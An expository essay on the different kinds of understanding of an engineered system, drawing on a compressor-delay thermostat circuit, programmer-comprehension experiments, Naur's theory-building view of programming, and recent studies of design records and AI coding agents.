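# Kinds and levels of understanding an engineered system

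## Four things one can know about a built system

An engineered system is something people build to do a job: a pump, an aircraft, a payroll program, a trained neural network. People need to understand such systems in order to use them, repair them, approve them for sale or supervise them. But "understanding" covers several sorts of knowledge, and one person seldom has them all. An operator can run a machine for years with no idea of what goes on inside it. An engineer can follow every wire in a cabinet and still not know what one of the components is there to prevent. Psychologists, philosophers, software researchers and security evaluators have all studied parts of the matter, mostly in separate vocabularies. Four kinds of understanding need separate names:

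- Knowing what it does: being able to say what outputs or effects a system gives under stated conditions.
- Knowing how it works: being able to trace how the parts and their interactions produce what the system does.
- Knowing why it was designed that way, or knowing the design rationale: knowing which purposes, constraints and rejected alternatives explain a design choice.
- Knowing how to change it safely: being able to modify a system and foresee which of its properties will survive the change.

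Working programmers have questions about all four. In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which such questions they had recently asked. Sixteen reports concerned what a piece of code does in a given case, and four concerned how it implements some behaviour. Nine developers wanted to know how to restructure code, in most cases without breaking it for existing users. LaToza and Myers used their own scheme of 21 categories and did not set out to find these four kinds. Their largest category, with 42 reports, is rationale, which covers why somebody wrote the code this way and, slightly more often, why they didn't write it some other way. The numbers count developers at a single company who mentioned a question, so they are only a loose guide to how often each question arises.

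### A thermostat with a delay

An air conditioner cools a room by using a motor-driven compressor to pump refrigerant round a loop. Many thermostats keep the compressor off for a few minutes after it stops, whatever the owner does with the controls. If someone turns the cooling off and soon turns it on again, it doesn't start right away. According to Honeywell Home's *What is compressor protection?*, the screen shows "Wait" in the meantime.

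A person who knows what the device does can predict this pause and will not call a repairer about it. But somebody who has learned only that "it waits a few minutes" would get some cases wrong, because they don't know the conditions under which the delay applies. Honeywell tells owners of its T8024 thermostat that a power interruption also triggers the five-minute timer. Hunter warns that the three-and-a-half-minute delay on one of its models does not prevent a rapid restart after a short power cut. On Emerson's Sensi thermostats, the owner has to switch the delay on in a phone app, according to Emerson's *A/C Protection*.

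To see how such a delay works, one has to look at a circuit, such as the one in Harter's 1972 patent, *Refrigerant Compressor Control-relay To Control Two Time Delays*. At startup, the current that energizes the compressor's relay must pass through an electronic switch inside a timer. When the thermostat stops the compressor, the relay releases and one of its auxiliary contacts closes, which powers the timer. A capacitor in the timer then charges slowly through a resistor. Until the capacitor is nearly charged, a transistor stays off, the electronic switch stays open, and closing the thermostat's contacts has no effect on the relay. After five minutes, the transistor turns on, the switch conducts, and the compressor can start again.

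Someone who can trace this can answer questions that Harter never discusses. If the power is cut in the middle of a run, the relay drops out and its contact closes. When the power returns, the timer starts from the beginning, so Harter's circuit should behave like the Honeywell and unlike the Hunter. Tracing also helps with faults. If the compressor never restarts, an obvious possible cause is a contact that fails to close, because the timer then gets no current and its switch never conducts.

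None of this explains why anyone would want a five-minute delay. Harter gives three reasons. A compressor's bearings may be short of oil in the first moments of a run, and a very short run ends before the supply becomes adequate. The oil also mixes with the refrigerant, and until it separates out, the compressor runs on a foam that lubricates badly. Finally, the motor draws a large current at each start, so frequent starts build up heat in the windings. *Refrigeration System With Delay Timing Mechanism* (Harris, 1972), a patent granted three weeks after Harter's, emphasises a different reason, which is that the delay lets the pressures in the refrigerant loop equalise before the motor has to start against them. This emphasis led Harris to a different design, in which a motor-driven cam makes the delay about five minutes after an ordinary run and up to two minutes longer after a very short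 one. If a safety switch has stopped the compressor, the delay is extended by as long as the bad condition lasts. A person who knows these reasons can defend the delay to an impatient customer, or judge whether a new type of compressor still needs it.

Reasons of this sort have many parts. In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant interviewed 20 software developers about what they look for when they ask why someone changed a program, and identified 15 components, including the goal, constraints, alternatives and side effects. A survey of 24 more developers helped show which components developers write down. Alternatives and constraints were among the least often recorded, and alternatives were also among the hardest to find later. Harter's patent gives unusually full reasons by that standard.

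Changing the circuit safely depends on both tracing how it works and knowing why it was designed that way. Harter's relay has a second auxiliary contact, which carries the current round the timer once the compressor is running. He designed the relay so that this contact closes a few milliseconds before the first one opens. If a repairer fits a new relay with the same coil and contacts but the reverse order, the timer loses its feed before the second contact closes, and its switch may open in that gap. If it does, the relay drops out just as the compressor is starting. The first contact then closes again and, by the logic of the circuit, another five-minute wait begins.

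Someone who traces the circuit carefully would catch that mistake but could miss a different one. Harter's circuit contains another timer, which for the first two minutes of each run overrides a switch that stops the compressor when suction pressure is low. Someone who removed this timer in July might notice no difference. In cold weather, the outdoor condenser can work so well that too little refrigerant reaches the indoor side at startup. The pressure then drops, and without the override the switch stops the compressor even though nothing is wrong with it. The wiring diagram shows the override, but one has to know about winter starts to predict what removing it will do in January.

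### Two questions that share the word "why"

"Why won't the compressor start?" has two good answers. One is that the capacitor has not charged yet, so the electronic switch is open. The other is that quick restarts wear out compressors. The first gives a cause of the behaviour, and the second gives a reason for the design. They are easy to confuse because the second also involves physical facts about oil and heat.

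One can tell them apart by asking what would happen if the facts were different. If the oil in this compressor had already settled, the delay would still last five minutes, because nothing in the circuit senses oil. A smaller capacitor would shorten the delay whatever the state of the oil, so the capacitor is part of the cause of today's wait. The oil affects the delay only through the designer, who expected it to foam and designed the circuit accordingly. Philosophers call this combination of physical structure and intended function the dual nature of artifacts, and they also have theories about what it takes to grasp why something happens.

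A behavior can have a cause without having a reason. A corroded contact, for example, may also delay a compressor, even though nobody intended the delay. Nine developers in LaToza and Myers's survey had faced a similar question about software: they could see what the code did but wanted to know whether someone had intended it.

People rarely notice that "why" is ambiguous. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, showed 100 adults "why" questions about animals, non-living natural things such as rocks, and artifacts, and asked what the questioner wanted to know. For artifacts, 95% of the choices went to the purpose of the feature; for non-living natural things, 87% went to how it came about. One artifact question was why a baking tool is full of holes, and its "how" option was about how the holes were formed, not how the tool works in use. The experiment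 therefore does not measure people's interest in mechanisms, but it does suggest that anyone who asks "why" about a machine and wants the cause needs to say so.

### Kinds and levels

Each kind of understanding answers a different question. The same kind can exist at several levels, which are ordered by depth or by abstraction. Harter's first drawing shows each timer as a plain box with three terminals, which is enough to trace how the relay and the timers interact. Further drawings show the transistors inside the boxes, and a physicist could go on to describe how charge behaves in a transistor. All three describe how the system works, at increasing depth. Rationale also has levels. The contacts close in a certain order so that the relay holds, and the relay has a timer so that the bearings last.

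Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, describe knowing a device's function as a high level of understanding and knowing its mechanism as a low one. Talking about levels is natural, but it can suggest that a person first learns what the device does, then how it works, and with that automatically learns why it was built that way and which changes are safe.

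Actual people's knowledge does not fit that pattern. The owner of a Lyric thermostat can learn from Honeywell Home's *Does the Lyric include compressor protection?* that rapid cycling strains the compressor, which is why there is a five-minute wait. Such an owner knows the main reason for the design but could not trace any of the wiring. An installer may know little more than a rule for safe handling. Honeywell Home warns installers of one of its thermostats that testing bypasses the compressor protection and that they should avoid cycling the compressor quickly. Zemla and Corral mention the opposite kind of case, which they think is rare. Archaeologists have studied the parts of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device, in growing detail, but its precise function remains uncertain.

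A person can understand a mechanism correctly and still make a wrong prediction. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating thermostats and found that they used two theories. In the feedback theory, which is roughly the one engineers hold, the thermostat switches the furnace on and off to hold a temperature. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. The valve theory is false of these furnaces, but Kempton estimated from a few small studies that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least part of it. It still serves them fairly well, because it correctly implies that a lower setting burns less fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must later warm everything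 up again. He was right about the thermostat but didn't consider that a cooler house loses less heat.

### What counts as understanding

All four definitions concern which questions a person can answer and which actions they can take. The feeling of having understood is no substitute for these abilities, because irrelevant things can change it. In Zemla and Corral's first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices, from staplers to cars, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.37 among students who saw pictures of the whole devices and 4.22 among those who saw the parts exposed. In a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures, true-or-false questions about the mechanisms of unrelated things lowered the average rating to 4.84, compared with 5.10 after questions about functions and 5.11 after no questions.

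Zemla and Corral propose that people asked how well they understand "how a device works" tend to consult their knowledge of what it is for. But unfamiliar parts may instead have reminded the first group of their ignorance, and the questions about mechanisms were harder, which could lower anyone's confidence. Older work supports the general finding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their understanding of everyday items such as zippers, write out step by step how some of them work, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, and the overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for procedures such as cooking pasta.

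The feeling can err in the other direction too. Kempton's clearest exponent of the valve theory, a well-educated man he calls Bill, described himself as ignorant about thermostats but then gave a detailed theory of them, with predictions and rules for operating the dial. Asking Bill how much he understood would have shown neither what he could do with a thermostat nor that his account of the mechanism was wrong.

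### Systems that AI designs

At least one person once had all four kinds of understanding of Harter's circuit, and he wrote much of it down. Later users and repairers needed less understanding because they could rely on his knowledge or that of other engineers. This may not be true of AI-designed AI, meaning an AI system whose code, training method or architecture is largely the work of other AI systems. There may be no person who ever knew why such a system was designed the way it was, or who could trace how it works.

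People may not notice that they lack this understanding. Zemla and Corral cite earlier experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises a similar worry about answers that come easily from a search engine or an AI. A supervisor who can ask an AI system to explain its design could make the same mistake.

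The practical concern is oversight, meaning people's ability to judge, correct, stop or refuse a system on grounds they can defend. These tasks may well require different knowledge. An operator can stop a compressor with a switch and some idea of what happens when the switch opens, but must understand contact order and winter starts to correct Harter's circuit. For AI systems designed by other AI systems, the question is which of the four kinds of understanding people must have themselves, and at what depth, to do each task.

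## How programmers understand code: Pennington's experiments

Computer programs are convenient for studying how people come to understand something that others have built. A program's text sets out its whole mechanism, so a researcher can ask exact questions about it and mark the answers right or wrong. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, tested professional programmers this way to find out what they grasp first when they read unfamiliar code. By an estimate she gives, professional programmers spent more than half their time changing and updating existing programs, mostly written by other people.

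### A program about client orders

Her example is a 15-statement program in COBOL, a business programming language that looks a little like English. The program reads a file of clients and the quantity each one ordered this month. It calculates the average order over all clients and the average over only those who ordered something, and prints the second.

The first three statements set three running totals to zero: the number of clients, the quantity ordered, and the number of inactive clients, who ordered nothing. Statement 4 reads the first record. Statement 5 repeats the block at the bottom of the listing, statements 11 to 15, until the program reads a record numbered 999999, which marks the end of the file. Each pass through the block counts the client, adds the client's order to the total, counts the client as inactive if the order is zero, and reads the next record. After the last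 pass, statements 6 to 8 subtract the number of inactive clients from the number of all clients and calculate the two averages. Statement 9 prints one of them, and statement 10 jumps to the exit.

Pennington describes this program in four ways, each of which makes some questions easy to answer and others hard. A goal hierarchy starts from what the program must produce and breaks that goal into smaller ones. For example, getting an average requires counting the clients, summing the orders and dividing. The hierarchy shows what the printed figure consists of, but not whether the program counts and adds in one pass through the file or in two separate passes.

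A data-flow diagram follows each piece of data from the file to the printout. It shows, for example, that the total number of clients affects the printed average, because the program subtracts the number of inactive clients from that total and divides by the result. Someone with a flowchart would have to find every mention of the client counter to learn this. The data-flow diagram does not show which average the program computes first, since neither depends on the other.

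The flowchart describes control flow, the order in which the program carries out its actions. It is the best place to check whether the program counts the end marker as a client. Each pass ends by reading a new record, and the program checks for the marker before it starts another pass, so it never counts the marker. The goal hierarchy doesn't show this, but the flowchart doesn't show that the adding and counting inside the loop are for computing the average.

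Pennington's last description is a table of conditions and actions, which lists what the program does in each possible state. For example, it shows that the number of inactive clients goes up whenever the current record is not the end marker and its order is zero. A reader can look up such conditions directly, but the table hides the sequence of actions and the goals.

### Eighty programmers and eight short programs

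These are descriptions of a text. Pennington wanted to find out which one programmers' memory of a program most resembles, without assuming that they carry any of them in their heads. One theory was that readers organise code by its structure, as sequences, loops and conditional branches. A rival theory, developed by Soloway and Ehrlich among others, was that experts know hundreds or thousands of standard patterns, called plans, and recognise them in the code. One simple plan is a running total, in which the program sets a figure to zero and then keeps adding to it.

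The theories group the COBOL statements differently. Statement 2 sets the total of orders to zero. The structural theory groups it with statement 4, which reads the first record, because both are in the opening sequence. The plan theory groups it with statement 13, which adds an order to the total. If memory stores two statements close together, seeing one should help a person recognise the other faster.

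Pennington tested this on 80 professional programmers, half of whom used COBOL and half FORTRAN, a language common in science and engineering. They studied eight 15-line programs for four and a half minutes each, with questions in between, and then had to say whether individual lines had appeared in the program. They were on average 105 milliseconds faster when the preceding line came from the same structural unit than when it came from the same plan. Among the quarter who understood the programs best, the difference was 237 milliseconds. A typical response took about two and a half seconds, so the effect is small, and it was only just statistically reliable. It would be weak evidence on its own, but the answers to the yes-or-no questions supported the same conclusion.

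| Subject of the question | Example for the COBOL program | Errors, all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total of orders start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the client count include the last record? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does the client count affect the average for ordering clients? | 28% |
| Conditions and actions | At the exit, does the record number have a known value? | 30% |
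| Goals | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing would produce 50% errors. These programmers, who had about ten years of professional experience, did only moderately better when asked what a 15-line program was for.

The pattern in response times was slightly different. After adjusting for question length, programmers correctly answered questions about single operations 0.33 standard deviations faster than their own average. Correct answers were 0.16 standard deviations faster for control flow, 0.11 faster for goals and 0.05 faster for data flow, but 0.06 slower for conditions. So programmers who knew a program's goal could state it fairly quickly, though many did not know it. Pennington infers that people either had this information ready in memory or could not easily work it out when asked.

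### Before and after a modification

Reading short pieces of code for a memory test is unlike normal programming, so Pennington followed it with a more natural task. She invited back 40 of the 80 programmers, those with the highest and lowest comprehension scores, and gave them a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to keep track of the space for cables in the design of industrial plants. The programmers studied it for 45 minutes, wrote a summary and answered 20 questions. They then had 30 minutes to change the program so that it produced an extra output file and a list of exceptions, and then answered 20 more questions. Half of them thought aloud as they worked.

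After the first 45 minutes, the programmers made the fewest errors on questions about control flow, slightly more on data flow, and more still on goals and conditions. In their summaries, 57% of the statements were about procedure and only 13% about what the program achieved. After Pennington used their explanations to discount lucky guesses, even the stronger group had got about 40% of the questions wrong, and the weaker group about 60%.

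The modification task changed this pattern. Programmers now made the fewest errors on data flow and goals, and more on control flow. The change was larger among those who thought aloud, although they were about as accurate overall as the silent group.

Pennington argues that the demands of the task produced the change more than the extra time did, since both groups had the same amount of time. Her comparison shows that something besides time mattered, but it may have been the talking. Nobody spent the extra half hour just reading, so the study cannot separate the effect of modifying a program from the effect of spending longer with it.

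### Program model and situation model

To explain the shift, Pennington used van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 theory of how people read prose, which proposes that a reader builds two linked representations. The textbase represents the text's statements and how they fit together. The situation model represents what the text is about. Someone who can recite the directions to a house but couldn't sketch a map of the route has a textbase without much of a situation model.

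Researchers call a reader's mental picture of a program's text and order of execution the program model, which is the counterpart of the textbase for code. The situation model is the reader's picture of what the program does in the world and which goals its parts serve. Pennington's 200-line program searches lists, merges files and adds numbers in the program model, while in the situation model it finds out how thick each cable is and whether the cables allotted to a space will fit. The programmers' summaries are consistent with this division, since they mostly used the vocabulary of files and searches to describe procedure and that of cables and space to describe goals. Pennington nevertheless calls her explanation speculative.

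Neither model matches any one of the four kinds of understanding. A good program model lets a person trace how the code works, at least at the level of its statements. A good situation model covers what the program does and what each part is for. This includes some of the design rationale, but a reader could have a good situation model without knowing which constraints the author faced or which alternatives they rejected.

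Programmers can also use each model to find mistakes in the other. In *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) reports that the best of the programmers who thought aloud kept moving between the program and the world. After working out a procedure, they asked what it meant for the cables, and if the answer made no sense, they went back to find where they had misread the code. They also used what they knew about the cables to predict what the code should contain, then checked.

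The weakest programmers mostly thought about either the program or the building, without connecting the two. Some followed the listing in great detail but seldom asked why the program needed a particular action, and they later misunderstood its purpose. Others guessed at a story about the building from a variable name or a single action, and the story was often wrong and occasionally fanciful.

Pennington compared people who had already scored high or low, so her results don't show whether checking one model against the other improves understanding. It plausibly does, but perhaps people who understand a program well find it easier to move between the models. To find out, someone would have to train programmers to check the models against each other and see whether they improved.

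### Starting from knowledge of the domain

Pennington's programmers were reading code that was new to them, but someone who has maintained three payroll programs will have a good idea of what a fourth must contain before reading it. In *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, von Mayrhauser and Vans compared six theories of how programmers understand code and combined parts of them into an integrated model. It keeps Pennington's two processes, building a program model and building a situation model upward from the text, and adds a top-down process from work by Soloway, Adelson and Ehrlich. Working top-down, a reader starts with an expectation about the whole program, breaks it into goals and looks for the code that meets each one. All three processes draw on knowledge in long-term memory, and a reader can switch between them at any point.

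Suppose a programmer reads unfamiliar code line by line and sees two values swapped inside a loop. Swapping is a common sign of sorting, and researchers call such signs beacons. The programmer guesses that the code sorts something and switches to working top-down, looking for the comparison that a sort needs. If the programmer finds something unrecognisable, they return to reading line by line.

Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999), in *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, looked for this switching in the field. They recorded four professionals thinking aloud, typically for two hours, as they tracked down faults in software of at least 40,000 lines. The four switched 562 times between thinking about the code, the algorithms and the application. (In this study "situation model" refers only to the middle level, that of algorithms, and the application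 has a "domain model" of its own.)

One of the four knew the programming language well but was new to the application, which involved communication protocols. Only 14% of his actions were at the level of the application, and his main idea about the fault was wrong. For another, who knew the application and had worked on the same code before, the figure was 47%. Four people with four different assignments are too few to show that knowledge of the application caused the difference, though the integrated model would predict that it did.

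Vans and her colleagues also classified the guesses that the programmers made as they worked. There were 112 about what something was or did, 85 about how the program accomplished something, and only 9 about why. In LaToza and Myers's survey, by contrast, rationale was the largest category of hard questions. The findings can both be true, because the survey asked which questions were hard to answer, and a programmer hunting a fault may not guess at reasons that nobody has recorded. Vans and her colleagues suggest this explanation, as well as lack of interest. They warn that people who don't know why earlier programmers made important decisions can badly degrade a program while fixing it.

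### Object-oriented programs

COBOL and FORTRAN programs of the time were mainly lists of steps, which may be why their readers grasped the steps first. In an object-oriented language such as C++, a programmer groups data and the operations on it into objects, which often represent things in the world, such as a student or a course. Advocates claimed that this is closer to how people naturally think about problems. If so, readers might form a situation model sooner.

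An experiment by Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck seemed to show just that. In *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, they gave 30 experts and 21 novices a C++ program of about 550 lines that managed the staff, students and courses of a small university. The novices were advanced students who already knew other languages. Everyone studied the program for 35 minutes and answered questions. They then spent 90 minutes either documenting it or reusing parts of it to write a program for a library, and answered more questions. Scores averaged 4.36 out of 6 for the situation model and 3.55 for the program model, and scores for the situation model were already higher after the first 35 minutes.

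Nobody knows whether the two sets of questions were equally hard. It may be easier to remember that a program has a class for schedules than that it contains a certain line of code. Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck accept in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a fuller account of the experiment, that they cannot validly compare the two scores. The same doubt applies less strongly to Pennington's error rates for her much simpler programs. It hardly affects her finding about the modification task, because she asked the same people matched questions at two times.

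Comparisons within one model are safer. Experts answered 75.9% of the situation-model questions correctly and novices 68.8%, but the two groups scored almost the same on the program-model questions, at 59.7% and 58.9%. The experts therefore understood better what the program was about and how its objects worked together, but remembered its text hardly any better than the novices did.

The task also mattered, at least for novices. Those who reused the code raised their situation-model score from 63.0% to 75.2%, about the same as the experts in that task, but their program-model score did not improve. Novices who documented the code had the same extra 90 minutes and rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, so time alone is less likely to explain the reuse group's gain. The reuse group had only ten novices, but the result suggests that people with limited experience can build a good situation model when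 they have to use the program for something.

Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck compared programming styles more directly in *An Empirical Study of Novice Program Comprehension*. They had 75 students in an introductory course read six short C++ programs, half of them object-oriented and half conventional. The students understood the conventional programs better overall, but they mainly understood the program model. Their knowledge of the object-oriented programs was more about the situation. The object-oriented programs dealt with rectangles, cars and a washing machine, while the conventional ones added up numbers and counted out change, so the subject matter may account for some of the difference.

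The distinction between the program model and the situation model has held up better than the claim that the program model comes first. It seems unlikely that people must always form them in that order. Pennington could not tell whether her programmers thought in procedures because minds work that way or because of their programming languages and training.

### From answering questions to making changes

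None of these studies measured whether a person could change a program safely. Pennington's programmers modified a program, but she analysed their answers and summaries rather than whether the new version worked. They also answered from memory, whereas at work they could have looked at the code.

Pennington's COBOL example illustrates the gap. Statement 7 computes the average over all clients, and nothing else in the 15 statements uses it. A reader with a perfect program model can see that deleting the statement would not change the printout. But whether the deletion is safe depends on whether code elsewhere uses the average and why somebody wanted it. Statement 8 divides by the number of clients who ordered something, which is zero in a month when nobody orders, so the division has no valid result. A programmer could answer all of her sample questions about this program without noticing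 that problem.

How much someone needs to know about code also depends on the change they want to make. Burkhardt and colleagues quote Koenemann and Robertson as saying that knowing how a piece of code works may be enough for one modification, while for another it matters greatly why the programmer chose that implementation.

Program size is another limitation. Von Mayrhauser and Vans doubt that results from programs of a few hundred lines apply to real systems, since a person can understand all of a small program but only part of a large one. An older experiment by Littman and colleagues found that programmers who read code systematically modified it more successfully than those who read only what they thought they needed. But nobody can read a system of 40,000 lines systematically before each repair.

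People wrote all the programs in these experiments, and readers depend on the conventions that human programmers share. Soloway and colleagues, cited by von Mayrhauser and Vans, reported that experts did much better on code that followed familiar patterns than on code that did not. The experiments did not test whether people build either model as well when an AI system writes the code. That is a question for newer research, such as a 2026 trial of engineers working with AI help.

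The cover story in Pennington's second study was that the programmer who normally maintained the code was leaving on holiday. Programmers doing real maintenance can often ask such a person about the code, and the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this person's knowledge of the program is a theory that no document can fully convey.

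## When documentation was not enough: Naur's compiler

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur supports this view with two cases he knew firsthand or from people directly involved. One concerns a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can carry out. Naur had designed compilers himself, but he doesn't identify this one.

A group that Naur calls A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for L plus a modest extension, M, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's compiler. Under a contract between the groups, A supplied the full program text with annotations, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

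While B was designing the extension, it sent its proposals to A for review. In several major cases, A's members found that B had proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's power and simplicity, instead of using facilities already built into it. They spotted these problems instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. B had not used the facilities even though it was highly motivated and the documentation it had received discussed them at length.

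Naur gives no technical details, but suppose the old compiler looks up every arithmetic operator in a single table, and M introduces a new operator. Adding one row to the table would be enough. A programmer who doesn't realise this might write special code for the new operator at each point where the compiler deals with arithmetic. Both versions would translate programs correctly, but in the second, anyone who later wants to change how operators work would have to find all the special code as well as the table.

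With A's advice, B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without guidance from A. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation, which the producer adapted to each site's sensors and displays. The producer's installation and fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, beginning at the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations also had documentation, and full guidance from the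 producer's staff. But they regularly got into difficulties because they had misunderstood the documentation, and the fault-finders could easily resolve these difficulties.

### What it is to have a program's theory

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he called a theory. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a theory is what a person needs in order to do something intelligently and also to explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Even planning where to put the furniture can involve a theory in this sense. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics can do more than recite it. They can see that it applies to pendulums as well as planets, and can recognise further cases.

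According to Naur, a programmer who has a program's theory can do three things that go beyond what the documents contain:

- relate the program to the world, by saying what each part of the text corresponds to and how the program handles any relevant aspect of the world;
- justify each part, by explaining why it is the way it is;
- respond constructively when someone wants the program to do something new.

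Justifying the parts means knowing why the program was designed that way. Responding to new demands requires knowing how to change it safely. For Naur, the programmer must not only foresee what will survive a change but also find a change that suits the existing structure. Relating the program to the world covers what the program does and some of its purposes, much as Pennington's best programmers connected their program and situation models. Naur does not treat tracing how the program works as a separate ability, though he expects newcomers to learn it along with the rest. Group B could presumably trace the compiler fairly well, since Naur never suggests that the group's patches would not have worked.

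### The argument from similarity

Naur argues that documents cannot supply this knowledge. Programs have to change because the world does, and a programmer can usually add a new behaviour in many correct ways. Some extend the existing design naturally and others are patches, and the choice affects every later change. To choose well, the programmer must see how the new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur says that nobody can state criteria for this kind of resemblance, just as nobody can for the resemblance between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine. Documents can contain only what somebody can state, so only people hold this part of the knowledge.

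This draws on Ryle's argument that intelligence cannot consist of following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need further rules for following it well, and so on without end. Naur later turned against Ryle, and his Turing Award lecture, *Computing Versus Human Thinking*, lists Ryle among the philosophers whose statements about mental life have no empirical support. But Naur still thought rules explain little about human knowledge, which he now described in terms of habits, following the psychologist William James.

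Naur also used this argument to explain why programs decay. Programmers without the theory can make a series of correct changes without noticing that they are destroying the program's structure, because only someone who can compare the text with other ways of writing it can see whether it is simple and well structured.

### Life, death and revival

If the theory is an essential part of a program, a program can die while its text stays the same. In Naur's terms, it lives as long as a team that has its theory controls the modifications, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People find out it is dead when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

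Newcomers can take over a program if they work closely with people who already have its theory, as a music student learns by playing under supervision. If everyone who had the theory has left, a new team can attempt what Naur calls revival. He says that re-establishing a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but he also warns that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the program text. These statements are consistent if he means that a new team can form some theory of an old program but cannot recover the original. He usually recommends that the team discard the text and solve the problem afresh, because he thinks this is more likely to produce a viable program and would cost no more.

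### Was the knowledge impossible to write down?

Two anecdotes are weak support for a claim about what is impossible. Measuring how much A's advice helped would require a similar group that had the documents but no advice. The programmers who later took over B's compiler come closest, but Naur doesn't say how experienced or rushed they were, or whether they read the documentation. The people who judged B's proposals had designed the structure and may have preferred solutions like their own. In the monitoring case, years of full-time practice could explain the fault-finders' advantage, and they did rely on one document, the annotated program text. In the same paper, Naur complains that people recommend programming methods without controlled experiments, but his own cases aren't controlled experiments either.

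The documentation also described the facilities that B overlooked, so B's failure doesn't show that the knowledge was impossible to write down. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, infers that B had the same information as A but didn't know which parts mattered for the task. If the compiler offered simple ways to add features, A could have written documentation that led newcomers to them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth went further in a reply to Naur, saying that better methods of documentation could communicate everything that maintenance requires.

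In *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, Miller quotes Knuth's reply and sides with Naur, arguing that having a theory means knowing how to do things. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. No document is an ability, so no document can contain a theory. That seems right, but Naur also needs to show that people can't acquire a theory from documents, and people do learn to cook from cookery books. A maintenance team needs to know whether good documents and practice on the program would give it the theory once the original programmers are gone.

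The argument from similarity has the same gap. Perhaps nobody can state criteria for when a new demand resembles an old one, but documents can contain worked examples, and people learn to recognise resemblances from examples. Naur says that familiarity with model solutions helps programmers form theories. His comparison with faces is also weaker now, because software has learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing the rules. A skill that resists being put into rules therefore need not be "inextricably bound to human beings", as he said a program's theory is. There is a wider dispute about how much of such tacit knowledge people could state if they tried.

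### Recording design decisions

Many software teams now keep architecture decision records, short documents that describe a design choice, its context and its consequences. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, recommends them for teams that build software with AI. One of her student teams had been adding features quickly, and by the eighth week simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. But none could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written down their reasons. Storey advises recording reasons at the time of the decision, because they can be difficult or impossible to recover later.

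Group B had plenty of written design discussion, so a record also has to reach the right person at the right moment. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) studied a version of this problem in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*. In a British government publishing system, decision 9 was to store every edition of a document in the application's own database. This presupposes decision 2, to have a local datastore. If the team reversed decision 2, it would have to review decision 9, but the record of decision 9 never mentions decision 2. Of 58 such dependencies in various projects, 16 were not mentioned in the later decision's record.

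Language models were fairly good at finding the dependencies. One open model found 85% of them, and 68% of its suggestions were right, while simple word matching found 44%. In 11 cases, the title of the earlier record shared few words with the later record. The model found about eight of these on average, and word matching found none. Two other language models supplied the reference answers, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Even so, recognising that two differently worded decisions are connected is close to the kind of judgement that Naur thought only people could make.

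No method can recover reasons that nobody recorded. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched the comments, discussions and reviews connected with 63 code changes in five well-known projects. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, the need for it in 34, rejected alternatives in 9 and constraints in none.

Records can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked developers' instruction files for AI coding agents. The files were mostly right about where things are, but the existing code already broke 33 of their 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which on the day those rules were written. Anyone who trusts such a rule learns how the team wants the program to be rather than how it is. In an experiment in *Stale Instruction Files Override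 the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence telling agents to follow the code stopped the rewriting.

One response is to keep knowledge in a form that a machine can check. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that code is a better medium than prose because people can run it to see whether the knowledge in it still holds. This works well for behaviour, but it would probably not have caught B's patches, which could have passed the same tests as A's solutions.

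### Can a language model rebuild the theory?

Coding agents are a new test of Naur's claim, since they normally begin each session with no memory of the project. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, points out that the agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a program works, which they test and revise. He regards this as theory building for practical purposes, but the agents can't keep the theory, so they have to try to revive it every session.

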